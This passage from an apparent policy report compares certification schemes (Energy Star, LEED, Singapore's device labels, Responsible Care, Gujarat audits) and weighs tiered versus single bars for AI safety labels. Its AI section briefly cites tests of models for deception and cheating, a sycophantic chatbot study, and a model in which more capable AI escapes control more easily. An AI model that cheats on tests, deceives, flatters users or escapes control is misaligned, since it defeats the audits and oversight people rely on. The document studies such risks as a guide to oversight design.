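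An industry association would use levels more often than a campaign group, because levels let it charge keen buyers more. Fischer and Lyon prove that an association that can offer several levels never chooses a single bar that every firm meets. In the first industry, the association would set its levels at 4 and 0.6, for an average improvement of just under 2.0. It would keep the basic level very low so that basic products don't compete much with the top ones.

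### When a rival scheme has levels too

If a campaign group and an association both offer levels, the model has only one stable outcome, in which both schemes have the same two levels. Each level is the standard that earns one kind of firm the most profit. This is half the highest standard those firms would accept from a single scheme, so the levels are 4 and 1 in the first industry.

The campaign group can't hold the top level at 6, because the association can offer 4, where low-cost firms earn more. It can't hold the basic level at 2 either, because the association can offer high-cost firms something easier. It does raise the association's basic level from 0.6 to 1, since high-cost firms earn more there. In the three industries in the table, average improvement is 35–40% lower than under the campaign group's best scheme without a rival. Fischer and Lyon conclude that competition between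 tiered labels always protects the environment less than the campaign group would alone, even when new producers can enter the industry. Competition between single-level labels, by contrast, sometimes helps.

Fischer and Lyon also find that the two scheme owners could both gain by agreeing to raise the top level and lower the basic one. In the first industry the gain is small, since levels of about 4.4 and 0.75 would bring the same total improvement as 4 and 1 and raise firms' combined profit by only about 2%.

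The prediction that rivals converge on identical levels doesn't match most markets. The FSC and SFI compete, and each has a single level. Fischer and Lyon suggest several reasons: firms' costs may be too similar for levels to be useful, shoppers may find several levels confusing, and a tiered scheme costs more to run. A campaign group that relies on boycotts may also need a simple message. They add that the number of labels was still growing when they wrote, so the market may not have settled. The model's reliable lesson is therefore the narrower one about the top level, that a scheme owner who adds an easy level should expect some firms that could do better to choose the easy one.

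### How firms respond to a line: fridges

In these models every firm does exactly what its level requires. Refrigerators in the United States come close to this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) awards the Energy Star label to fridges that use a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum for their size and type. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the efficiency of full-size fridges on sale from 2003 to 2011. Most just met either the legal minimum or the Energy Star line, and few went much further, a pattern economists call bunching. Each large manufacturer sold fridges at both points, so the split isn't between careful and careless companies.

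Houde then measured how much the label added to a fridge's price. When the EPA tightened the requirement in April 2008, many models lost the label although nothing about them had changed, so Houde could compare their prices with those of other models before and after. Two other comparisons used a group of fridges that lost the label in 2010 because of a testing problem, and pairs of models that were identical except for their energy use. The three comparisons gave a premium of 1% to 6% of the price, which matches Houde's earlier estimate that buyers would pay $16 to $75 a fridge for the label. Manufacturers and retailers therefore captured most of the value that buyers placed on the label.

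The 2008 comparison is weaker evidence than this match suggests. In the main analysis, losing the label lowered the price shoppers paid by 0.9% to 2.9% relative to other fridges. When Houde left out models that had never had the label, the effect on the price paid was clearly different from zero in only one of four versions of the analysis. The effect on manufacturers' list prices was more consistent.

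Manufacturers also put the label on fancier products. A quarter of the models that met the 2008 requirement had a stainless steel finish, compared with 9% of those that never qualified. Some buyers rely on the label and will pay far more for it than the electricity savings are worth. Others ignore the label and check the running costs, and a large group ignores energy use altogether. A company that can't tell these buyers apart can still sort them by offering both a plain fridge and a better-equipped one with the label.

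Buyers who rely on a yes-or-no label treat all labelled fridges as equally efficient, so a manufacturer earns little from them by exceeding the requirement. *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018) estimated from a model of the appliance market that Energy Star can crowd out more efficient products and leave consumers worse off. The programme did better in scenarios with a very strict requirement or low energy prices. This supports setting a high bar for a single-level label, or adding a second level so that companies gain something by exceeding the first.

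### How firms respond to several lines: buildings

LEED, the green-building certificate, has four levels, and its published scores show the effect of having several thresholds. Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, studied 5,238 new buildings certified under versions of the standard with 69 possible points. A building needed 26 points to be Certified, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum.

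| Line | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Silver (33 points) | 66 | 494 |
| Gold (39 points) | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum (52 points) | 1 | 65 |

The thirty-ninth point probably improves a building about as much as the thirty-eighth, so the jump must come from the value of the "Gold" label. Matisoff and colleagues estimated how many buildings the lines had moved by removing the scores closest to each line and drawing a smooth curve through the rest. They concluded that almost 19% of buildings scored higher than they would have without the lines. They found no such jump at 43, an arbitrary score where nothing changes for the owner.

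The buildings didn't improve by much. Matisoff and colleagues estimate that the lines added 1,570 to 4,190 points in total, or 0.3 to 0.8 points per building on an average score of 37. Some of the buildings at 39 might also have reached 41 or 42 if Gold had required it, and the smooth curve can't distinguish them from buildings that climbed from 37. The extra points may not represent much improvement either, because a builder one point short of Gold will look for the cheapest one left. Rysman, Simcoe and Wang note in *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards* that builders can earn points cheaply by installing bicycle racks and showers, or expensively by cleaning up polluted land.

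A later set of 30,000 projects shows similar clustering under a newer scoring system. Building Enclosure, a trade magazine, reports that the most common score in the Gold band was exactly the minimum, and in the Silver band one point above it. Among buildings with the basic certificate, however, the most common score was 48, two points short of Silver. Some of these projects may have aimed for Silver and been refused points. Assessors often reject claims for points at first, so many teams aim a few points above the minimum for the level they want.

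Most LEED buildings in Matisoff and colleagues' sample earned more than the lowest level, with 21% Certified, 34% Silver, 40% Gold and 5% Platinum. But their owners had chosen to pay for a green certificate, so they probably cared more than most about a good result. Non-profit owners were twice as likely as government or commercial ones to reach Platinum.

Rysman and colleagues found that builders tend to pick a level that sets them apart from certified buildings nearby. If most of those have high ratings, a builder is more likely to choose a lower one, because only so many tenants will pay for Platinum. Adding levels to a label can therefore lead builders to aim lower as well as higher.

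Rysman and colleagues used their estimates to simulate a LEED with two levels instead of four. Some builders at the lower levels invested more to reach the higher one, but others lost a reason to go beyond the minimum, and total investment fell. Among the two-level versions they simulated, investment was highest when the line fell between the old Silver and Gold. A line at Platinum was too hard to reach to influence many builders, and a line at Silver let those who would have gone for Gold stop early. The simulation covers only buildings that joined LEED, so it can't show whether fewer levels would have attracted or put off other owners.

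### Singapore's four levels for connected devices

Security labels for internet-connected devices are a closer comparison for AI safety labels than fridge labels are, because buyers can't judge the security of software and attackers keep finding new weaknesses. The specialists in *Ask the Experts* (2020), a study of what such a label should contain, discussed having several levels above a secure minimum. They saw a risk that manufacturers would aim for the lowest level, since buyers would take even that as a sign that the device was safe. Having several levels also doesn't guarantee that manufacturers will take part. The testing company Underwriters Laboratories published a five-level standard in 2019, from bronze to diamond, but had certified no devices by January 2020.

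Singapore launched its own label in October 2020. The table combines the requirements in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* with the fees in the agency's *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025). A device must also pass every level below the one it applies for.

| Level | What it adds | Application fee since April 2025 (Singapore dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No common mistakes such as default passwords; security updates; a way to report weaknesses | 57 |
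| 2 | All mandatory requirements of a European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645 | 142 |
| 3 | Secure development practices; a laboratory scans the software for known critical weaknesses and malware | 633 |
| 4 | A laboratory attacks the device to see whether it resists common methods | 2,347 |

Level 2 adds requirements for the device, while Levels 3 and 4 add much more checking, so the asterisks on the label reflect both how demanding the standard is and how well someone tested the claim. A Level 2 camera might withstand the Level 4 attacks, but nobody has tested it against them. The fees also leave out most of the cost. Since April 2025, even Level 1 applicants have had to hire an approved laboratory to review their applications.

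The agency's *CLS Full Product List* contained 897 active and archived products in early December 2026, but it gave no totals by level. The ten newest entries were two products at Level 1, six at Level 2, none at Level 3 and two at Level 4. In March, the ten newest on the agency's earlier *CLS(IoT) Product List* were one at Level 1 and nine at Level 2. ASUS made fourteen of the fifteen Level 2 products in the two groups, and nearly all twenty products were Wi-Fi equipment. The sample is too small and lopsided to show how the 897 products divide by level, but it does show a large company regularly going one level above the minimum.

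Shoppers may have little to do with that. The label is voluntary for most devices but mandatory for Wi-Fi routers, according to slides from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. Routers now need Level 1 to be sold there and will need Level 2 from 2027, according to *Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers*, a guide by the consultancy Eleos Compliance. Foreign recognition gives manufacturers another reason to seek higher levels. Germany accepts a Singapore label of Level 2 or above as equivalent to its own, South Korea accepts Level 3 as equivalent to its "Basic" certificate, and manufacturers can apply for Finland's label and Singapore's Level 3 or 4 together. Higher levels therefore bring access to more markets, which manufacturers can value without knowing whether shoppers read the asterisks on the label.

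### Raising a single bar

A scheme owner can also start with a bar that many firms can meet and raise it later, as Energy Star has done repeatedly. As a rule of thumb, the EPA considers tightening a requirement once about half of the products sold in a category qualify, because by then buyers can no longer use the label to find the better ones. It also takes into account the federal minimum and what new technology makes possible.

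For refrigerators, the line was 10% below the legal maximum for electricity use until the end of 2003, 15% from January 2004 and 20% from April 2008. The move from 15% to 20% cut the electricity a labelled fridge could use by about 6%. The EPA usually announces a new requirement a year ahead. Houde found that manufacturers began selling models that met the new line in the year of the announcement and stopped selling the old ones after it took effect. The cluster of models at the line moved with it each time, and the cluster at the legal maximum shrank.

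When the bar rose in 2008, 1,193 of the 2,752 fridge models sold that year by the large retailer that Houde studied lost the label. Manufacturers and retailers had to remove it from all stock, including fridges already in shops. Yet no manufacturer had to leave the scheme, because each could keep selling its old model without the label while it brought out a new one that qualified. A label for a whole company is less flexible, because a forestry firm that can't meet a stricter rule loses its certificate and the customers who insist on one.

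This record doesn't prove that the rising bar caused the whole improvement. Fridges might have become more efficient anyway as compressors and insulation got better. But the sharp clusters at 10%, then 15%, then 20% are hard to explain without the label, since there is no engineering reason to favour round numbers.

### Keeping room at the top

A label with several levels can run out of levels. The EU's energy label for appliances began in the 1990s with classes from A to G. As products improved, many reached class A, and the EU added A+, A++ and finally A+++. It also banned the least efficient products from sale. By the mid-2010s a new household fridge had to be at least A+, so the least efficient models on sale had a grade that sounded excellent.

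The EU returned to an A to G scale in March 2021 for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. Many appliances that had been A+++ dropped to B, C or lower, although the machines were the same. To keep too many products from reaching the top classes again, the 2017 regulation behind the change requires the European Commission to set each new scale so that no product is expected to reach A at launch and most models need at least ten years to get there. The Commission must consider a new scale once 30% of the products sold in the EU are in class A, or 50% are in classes A and B.

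An empty top class gives even the best manufacturer something to aim for. But a company that had spent money to reach A+++ saw its product drop to a C, and shoppers who remembered the old scale could easily have taken that for poor quality. The EU's label is compulsory, so a disappointed company couldn't leave it for a rival scale run by a campaign group or trade association. A voluntary scheme that relabelled its best members as average would take a bigger risk, because they could leave.

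Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars in Europe, keeps its five-star scale and changes what each star requires. When it published its first results in 1997, carmakers argued that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. A Volvo earned four within months, and a Renault earned the first five in 2001. Euro NCAP later introduced a single overall rating that also covers the protection of children and pedestrians and equipment that helps prevent crashes.

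Euro NCAP raised its bar so far that the Fiat Punto, which earned five stars in 2005, got none when essentially the same design was retested in 2017. The stars alone would therefore have misled a buyer comparing a five-star car from 2005 with a three-star car from 2017. Euro NCAP publishes the test year with each rating and treats ratings as expired after about six years. The plus grades on the EU's energy label caused the opposite problem, because an appliance rated A kept its grade even after A had come to mean poor efficiency.

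### What makes a rise believable

Firms invest ahead of a stricter bar only if they expect it to take effect and to lose something when it does. Announcing a date helps most when firms have time to act on it. Energy Star gave fridge makers a year's notice, which was long enough for them to have new models ready. Singapore revised the requirements for Levels 2 and 3 in October 2022 with immediate effect, which left applicants no time to redesign their products. Its planned move to Level 2 for routers gives firms more warning.

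Firms also notice when a deadline is postponed. American cities that had prepared for the web accessibility deadline before it was postponed late in the process may well wait longer to prepare for the next one.

Expiry dates make firms meet new rules to keep their labels. Singapore's device labels normally last three years, after which a manufacturer has to apply again under the rules then in force. If labels never expired, a higher bar would apply only to new applicants, and firms that already had the label could keep it while doing less. Shorter terms keep labels more up to date, but each renewal brings new fees and laboratory work, which are hardest on small firms because they have fewer sales to spread the expense over.

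If a scheme owner tightens the standard whenever many products meet it, firms have a reason not to show how much they can do. Houde suggests this as one possible explanation for the shortage of fridges that clearly beat the Energy Star requirement, since manufacturers may hold back better technology in the hope of an easier requirement next time. This incentive is stronger in an industry with a few large firms, where each knows that its own best product may set the next bar for everyone, including itself. A timetable fixed in advance removes the incentive, but the scheme owner then has to guess how fast the industry can improve.

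## Checking and expulsion: whether certified firms really meet the bar

Raising the bar achieves little if firms can keep the label without meeting it. In Sweden, about two-thirds of certified forest plots had fewer living trees after felling than the ten per hectare that both forestry labels required. A strict label with weak checks can therefore improve firms' practices less than an easier one that its owner enforces.

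Fischer and Lyon's formulas can show the size of this effect if we assume that a firm with the label does either all the required work or none of it. If an auditor catches it doing none, it loses the label and the premium. The firm does the work only if the work costs less than the premium multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The table applies this rule to the wide-cost industry, where the premium is 2.30 for a bar of 9 and 0.69 for a bar of 1.

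| Chance of catching a firm that does nothing | Total improvement, bar of 9 | Total improvement, bar of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.07 |

The strict label loses its lead once half of the cheats go uncaught. Weak checks hurt it more because a firm that cheats on it avoids more work for each unit of premium. The example also assumes that applying is free, so firms that would never do the work apply anyway and hope to pass. The label then attracts the wrong firms, those far below the bar.

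Codes that American trade associations launched in the early 1990s varied in the same two ways: how ambitious their goals were and how firmly they committed members to act on them (Nash, *Industry Codes of Practice*). The textile makers' and chemical distributors' codes both called on members to look after what customers did with their products. But textile makers only had to describe how they had worked with customers on environmental concerns, while distributors had to stop selling to customers whose practices conflicted with the code.

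### Responsible Care: a long code with no outside checks

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency plans.

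King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how little this required in practice. The codes listed procedures and left each firm to set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing cuts in waste but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent in the results, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check them. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

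King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms anyway. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government every year, and King and Lenox used the reports from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below the estimated normal level for a plant of its size and type that year.

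Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members in 1990, as were large, well-known firms and those in dirtier branches of the industry. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved relative to their peers more slowly than non-members did. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

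The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to firms that hadn't joined, in which case it changed behaviour mostly among non-members. They also warn that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

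The programme also had effects that emissions data don't measure. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized member firms, all of which had begun to audit the carriers that transported their chemicals and to demand more of distributors. A few had dropped distributors that didn't meet their demands. A manufacturer can do this easily, but an association that depends on its members' fees has a reason to keep careless members.

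The distributors responded with stricter checks. Their association ended the memberships of three companies in 1995 for refusing to let an outside firm review their policies, and later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. By April 2000 auditors had completed more than 120 on-site reviews and told only three companies to undergo another. Firms that expected to fail may already have left, but the auditors also checked only whether procedures existed. So for distributors of especially hazardous chemicals, 18 manufacturers paid for a further inspection that covered practices such as how workers unloaded trucks. The distributors had no say over the inspectors' fees, because the manufacturers, who relied on the results, paid those fees.

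*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. At least one programme tended to attract the more polluting firms, and another attracted the cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion kept polluters out, but the pattern makes sense, since a firm that expects to lose the label has less reason to apply.

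Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that the association also set up a way to discipline members, and credits the original study with helping to bring the changes about. King thinks the changes helped, because later research found that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduce toxic waste. The association changed several things at once, so the later research doesn't show which of them mattered.

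### Outside audits and who pays for them

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, had the outside audits that Responsible Care lacked, and some buyers valued them. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their direct suppliers to hold an ISO 14001 certificate. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but Ford insisted in early negotiations on an independent third-party audit, according to Nash.

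ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, certifies that a company manages a problem in an orderly way but sets no limit on the harm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also points out that companies choose and pay their own ISO 14001 auditors. An auditor who fails a client may lose it to a more forgiving competitor.

Duflo and colleagues measured how this arrangement affected audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their licences every two years and could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper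 audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two heavily polluted regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

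| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money |
| Fee per audit (rupees) | About 24,000 on average | 45,000 |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 depending on how closely the readings matched the rechecks |

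Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors, to compare reported and real pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, 29% of audits wrongly reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Unlike the refrigerator makers, who had to build better fridges to reach the threshold where they bunched, these auditors only had to write down a lower number.

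Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. The legal limit hadn't changed, so better checking alone had raised the bar in practice.

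The experiment tested the new rules as a package, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent the numbers if nobody rechecked them. Rechecks would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. The results may also depend heavily on the regulator's power to fine a plant or cut off its electricity. A plant that could lose only a voluntary label would have less to fear from a truthful report.

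### Who checks AI companies

AI assurance means testing or auditing AI systems, and the organisations behind them, and reporting whether claims about them are true. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people in or close to this work on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They call an assessor "third-party" only if it has no contract with the company it assesses, for example because a government appointed it. An outside auditor the company hires is "second-party". By these definitions, much of what companies advertise as independent AI auditing is second-party work, with the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat.

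The White House accord of September 2026 may not change that, because it does not specify who may carry out its audits. Accreditors watch ISO/IEC 42001 auditors at work, but auditors who know they are being watched will be careful that day. Gujarat's rechecks instead repeated the measurements after the auditor had left.

An honest auditor also needs to see enough of a company to judge whether it meets the bar. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that outside checks of the leading developers covered mainly narrow technical questions. Specialist groups tested particular models for dangerous abilities, deception or hacking skill, and other auditors certified the companies' security. The paper found little evidence that outsiders checked whether a company followed its own safety framework, or how its staff used powerful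 models before release.

Giving auditors more access improves an audit but makes a leak more likely. An auditor who can read a developer's code and logs could expose that material to thieves, so companies prefer to keep such work in-house, where the auditor is less independent. Gomez and colleagues suggest compromises, such as letting outsiders examine sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about two of every three releases. With a proposed scale called AI Assurance Levels, covered in the discussion of tiering an AI certificate, buyers could see how deeply an assessor had looked.

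Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the United Kingdom sell AI assurance goods or services, of which about 80 specialise in it. They also cite evidence that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply. People who can do the hardest work may still be scarce, since the interviewees wanted auditors to understand data science, law and risk management, and doubted that one person could master all three. Skills also go out of date, and one interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents overlap only 20% with those for earlier generative models.

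Nearly all the interviewees thought that training and certifying auditors would help, but they disagreed on who should do it, and many proposed their own organisation. Some experienced auditors saw no need for a certificate. If they don't get one, holding a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against auditors who break professional rules, as Gujarat's regulator could on paper. Auditing requirements can also become so demanding that only the largest firms can meet them, and one interviewee said the EU's rules for online platforms had given that market to the four biggest accountancy firms.

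Better auditors can't make up for a vague standard. One interviewee said a company could satisfy parts of ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". A precise standard, however, may accurately measure the wrong thing. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software and specifies the calculation, but the calculation doesn't show whether the software picks good candidates, so a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone could pass.

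The public may already think AI tools are checked more than they are. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. People who believe that won't notice when a product lacks a safety label.

### How the height of the bar changes the checking

A higher bar puts more pressure on auditors to pass their clients. An honest auditor rarely has to fail anyone when nearly every applicant meets the standard, but if half fall short, it must fail half of its clients and risk losing their business. A scheme owner who raises the bar therefore has more need to choose the auditors itself and pay them from a common fund, which it can fill by charging every applicant the same fee.

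Honest checking also costs more. The new rules in Gujarat raised the average fee by almost 90%, before the cost of rechecks. A rise like that is hardest on a lenient label, because its members earn little from the label. Rechecking only a random fifth of results limits the cost, and barring cheats for several years can make even a modest chance of detection a stronger deterrent. A strict label has fewer members to watch, which helps when good testers are scarce, although applicants who fail also take up testers' time.

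If each company with a label has a 1% chance every year of a public scandal that shows it was breaking the rules, a label with five members has about a 5% chance of at least one scandal in a year. With 100 members the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The owner of a large scheme should therefore expect scandals and have an expulsion procedure ready. Each scandal does less damage in a large scheme, because buyers can see hundreds of members that haven't failed, whereas in a scheme of five it discredits a fifth of the members and buyers may reasonably wonder about the other four.

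Members of a large scheme can still damage each other. SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* reports that 21 American state legislators urged the American Chemistry Council to expel three flame retardant makers for breaking the rules of Responsible Care. Once critics know that a scheme can expel members, they will blame its owner for the ones it keeps.

Expelling a company is hardest when the scheme depends on that company. Lenox thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed if leading firms such as Dow and DuPont had left. A label for the most advanced AI models would have only a handful of possible members, so losing one of the largest would seriously weaken it.

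King and Lenox conclude that well-informed outsiders may have to impose the penalties. Their example is the American nuclear industry, where a small group of operators inspects its own members' plants. The group has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. The EU's AI Office could play a similar role for advanced AI, because its powers also apply to developers that haven't signed the Code of Practice.

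## Where the comparison with other labels fails for AI

Nearly all the evidence on how high to set a label's bar comes from timber, food, websites, fridges and buildings. When a certified logging company spares ten hectares of forest, those hectares stay standing whatever an uncertified neighbour does, so researchers can add up the benefit firm by firm. A severe AI accident could harm people everywhere, including the customers of careful developers, so the risk to everyone depends on the chance that at least one developer causes such an accident.

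### One accident is enough

If each developer has its own chance p of causing a severe accident over some period, and the accidents are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)...

Suppose there are two leading developers and three others. A strict label attracts only the leaders and cuts their risk by 90%. A lenient label attracts all five and cuts each developer's risk by 40%. The table shows the chance of at least one accident under these invented numbers.

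| Risk per developer | No label | Strict label | Lenient label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders 1% each, others 5% each | 16.0% | 14.4% | 9.8% |
| Leaders 5% each, others 1% each | 12.4% | 3.9% | 7.6% |

The better label depends on which firms are the most dangerous, because a 90% cut removes 0.9 percentage points from a 1% risk and 4.5 from a 5% risk. Multiplying the number of firms by the cut each one makes ignores this difference, and it puts the labels nearly level in both rows, at 1.8 for the strict one and 2.0 for the lenient one. When the risks are small, the strict label reduces total risk more if the leaders account for more than about 44% of it.

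When developers' risks are small, they nearly add up, as pollution does. The five risks in the first row sum to 17%, and the true total is 16.0%. When the risks are large, the total falls well below the sum. If two developers each had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 75%, and making one of them perfectly safe would only lower it to 50%.

Nobody knows which row is more accurate. In Gray Swan's cheating test, the worst models came from outside the two leading companies, which fits the first row. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, assumes that danger rises with capability because more capable models can escape control more easily. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in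 every major operating system and browser. A weaker model that cheats more often may be capable of far less damage.

A strict label could also raise the risk from developers that don't join. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between two countries in which only the leader holds back, either by keeping to a ceiling on risk or by using only older models for its research. Under the ceiling, the leader's own risk falls from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, its part of the total risk grows from 13 points to 47, and the total rises from 80% to 97%. When the leader uses only older models, its own risk falls to 68%, but if the follower keeps racing, its part grows to 36 points and the total rises to 87%. A label that slowed only the most careful developers might have the same effect.

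*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes instead, in a model of two firms, that the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of safety research. The follower can race without adding to the danger until it catches up, so only the leader needs to pause. The two models differ on whether a second-best AI system is dangerous in its own right. If it is, the label has to reach the followers, which favours a lenient bar; otherwise, a strict bar that only the leaders meet provides most of the benefit.

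*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that a single rule binding every developer would cut catastrophe risk from 75% to 5.8%, or from 25% to 3.8% if the modellers start from a lower estimate. The direction of these results is more useful than their size because, according to the paper, the 75% comes from a worked example by one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. No voluntary label can bind every developer, and the problem gets worse as their number grows. *To regulate or not* (2019) found that a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that ignores safety and wins the race. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends assessing every leading developer, not only the most safety-conscious, and calls a legal mandate a hedge in case market forces are too weak.

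### Whether anyone pays for an AI safety label

There is little evidence on the price premium for AI safety labels, and most of it comes from asking people how they feel about a label. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with about 1,200 people and fictional AI systems. In the largest, 846 people, most of them in the UK, rated a tool that either screened job applications or recommended music. Their intention to use it averaged 4.04 with a "trustworthy AI" label and 3.40 without, on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. On average, the label moved people from mild reluctance to indifference.

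People who saw a labelled system rated a second, unlabelled one lower than people who hadn't seen a labelled system (3.03 against 3.32). Part of a label's premium can therefore come from making unlabelled products look worse, which gives firms a reason to join. But the researchers told participants that the second system had no label, whereas shoppers would have to notice this themselves.

The label raised trust about as much for music recommendations as for job applications. In another experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one. Printing the principles costs a scheme owner nothing, so a lenient label could gain as much trust from listing them as a strict one. Under Fischer and Lyon's formulas, a lenient bar is the better choice when buyers pay the same for any label.

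*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), however, found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses the theory that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little for very good or very bad ones. *Certified But Imperfect* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people lose more trust in an unreliable AI system if it was certified, which is an argument against a very low bar.

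Trust doesn't always change what people do or pay. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A banner warning about this changed how they saw the chatbot, but the chatbot influenced them just as much. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied what people would pay for AI agents that handle everyday tasks. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but among people willing to pay, trust didn't predict the amount. If that also holds for labels, a certificate may bring a company more customers without letting it charge more. Usercentrics' *Over half of consumers will pay more for brands that are transparent* (2026) reports that 52% of consumers would pay extra, 7% on average, for openness about how AI uses their data. But Usercentrics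 commissioned the survey and sells privacy software, and respondents had no money at stake.

The best evidence involving real money concerns privacy. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, had 610 people use a simulated online shop whose AI assistant might leak their data to a pricing algorithm. Participants could then bid for a label guaranteeing no leak in the next round. The bid that made financial sense was 15 coins, worth 30 cents. The average bid was 17.7 coins among people who had used the assistant and 13.6 among those who hadn't.

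So people will pay for protection when the harm would fall on them, soon and in an amount they can calculate. The researchers call their result an upper bound because their label was perfect and everyone believed it. Nobody in the experiment could pay to protect strangers, which is what buyers would be doing if a label covered weapons misuse or loss of control.

Buyers can also use information without paying for a label. In Erlei, Cau and colleagues' *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants chose among ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing participants each system's accuracy score helped them avoid the bad ones, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The benefit shrank when most of the systems were bad. A market with mostly poor products may therefore need a minimum standard before published scores help much.

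Governments could create a premium for certified AI by buying nothing else, as the US government did for efficient computers. American purchasing rules have started to cover AI, but for other purposes. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office lets agencies ask language-model vendors for details of training and testing, in connection with its "Unbiased AI Principles" (Fox Rothschild (2025)). A contract clause proposed in early 2026 covered data rights, disclosure, security and performance, according to Password Protected (2026). California was setting certification requirements for its own AI vendors that could conflict with the federal ones, Morgan Lewis (2026) warned in April. A vendor selling to both governments might have to pay for two certificates, leaving less money to meet a demanding standard.

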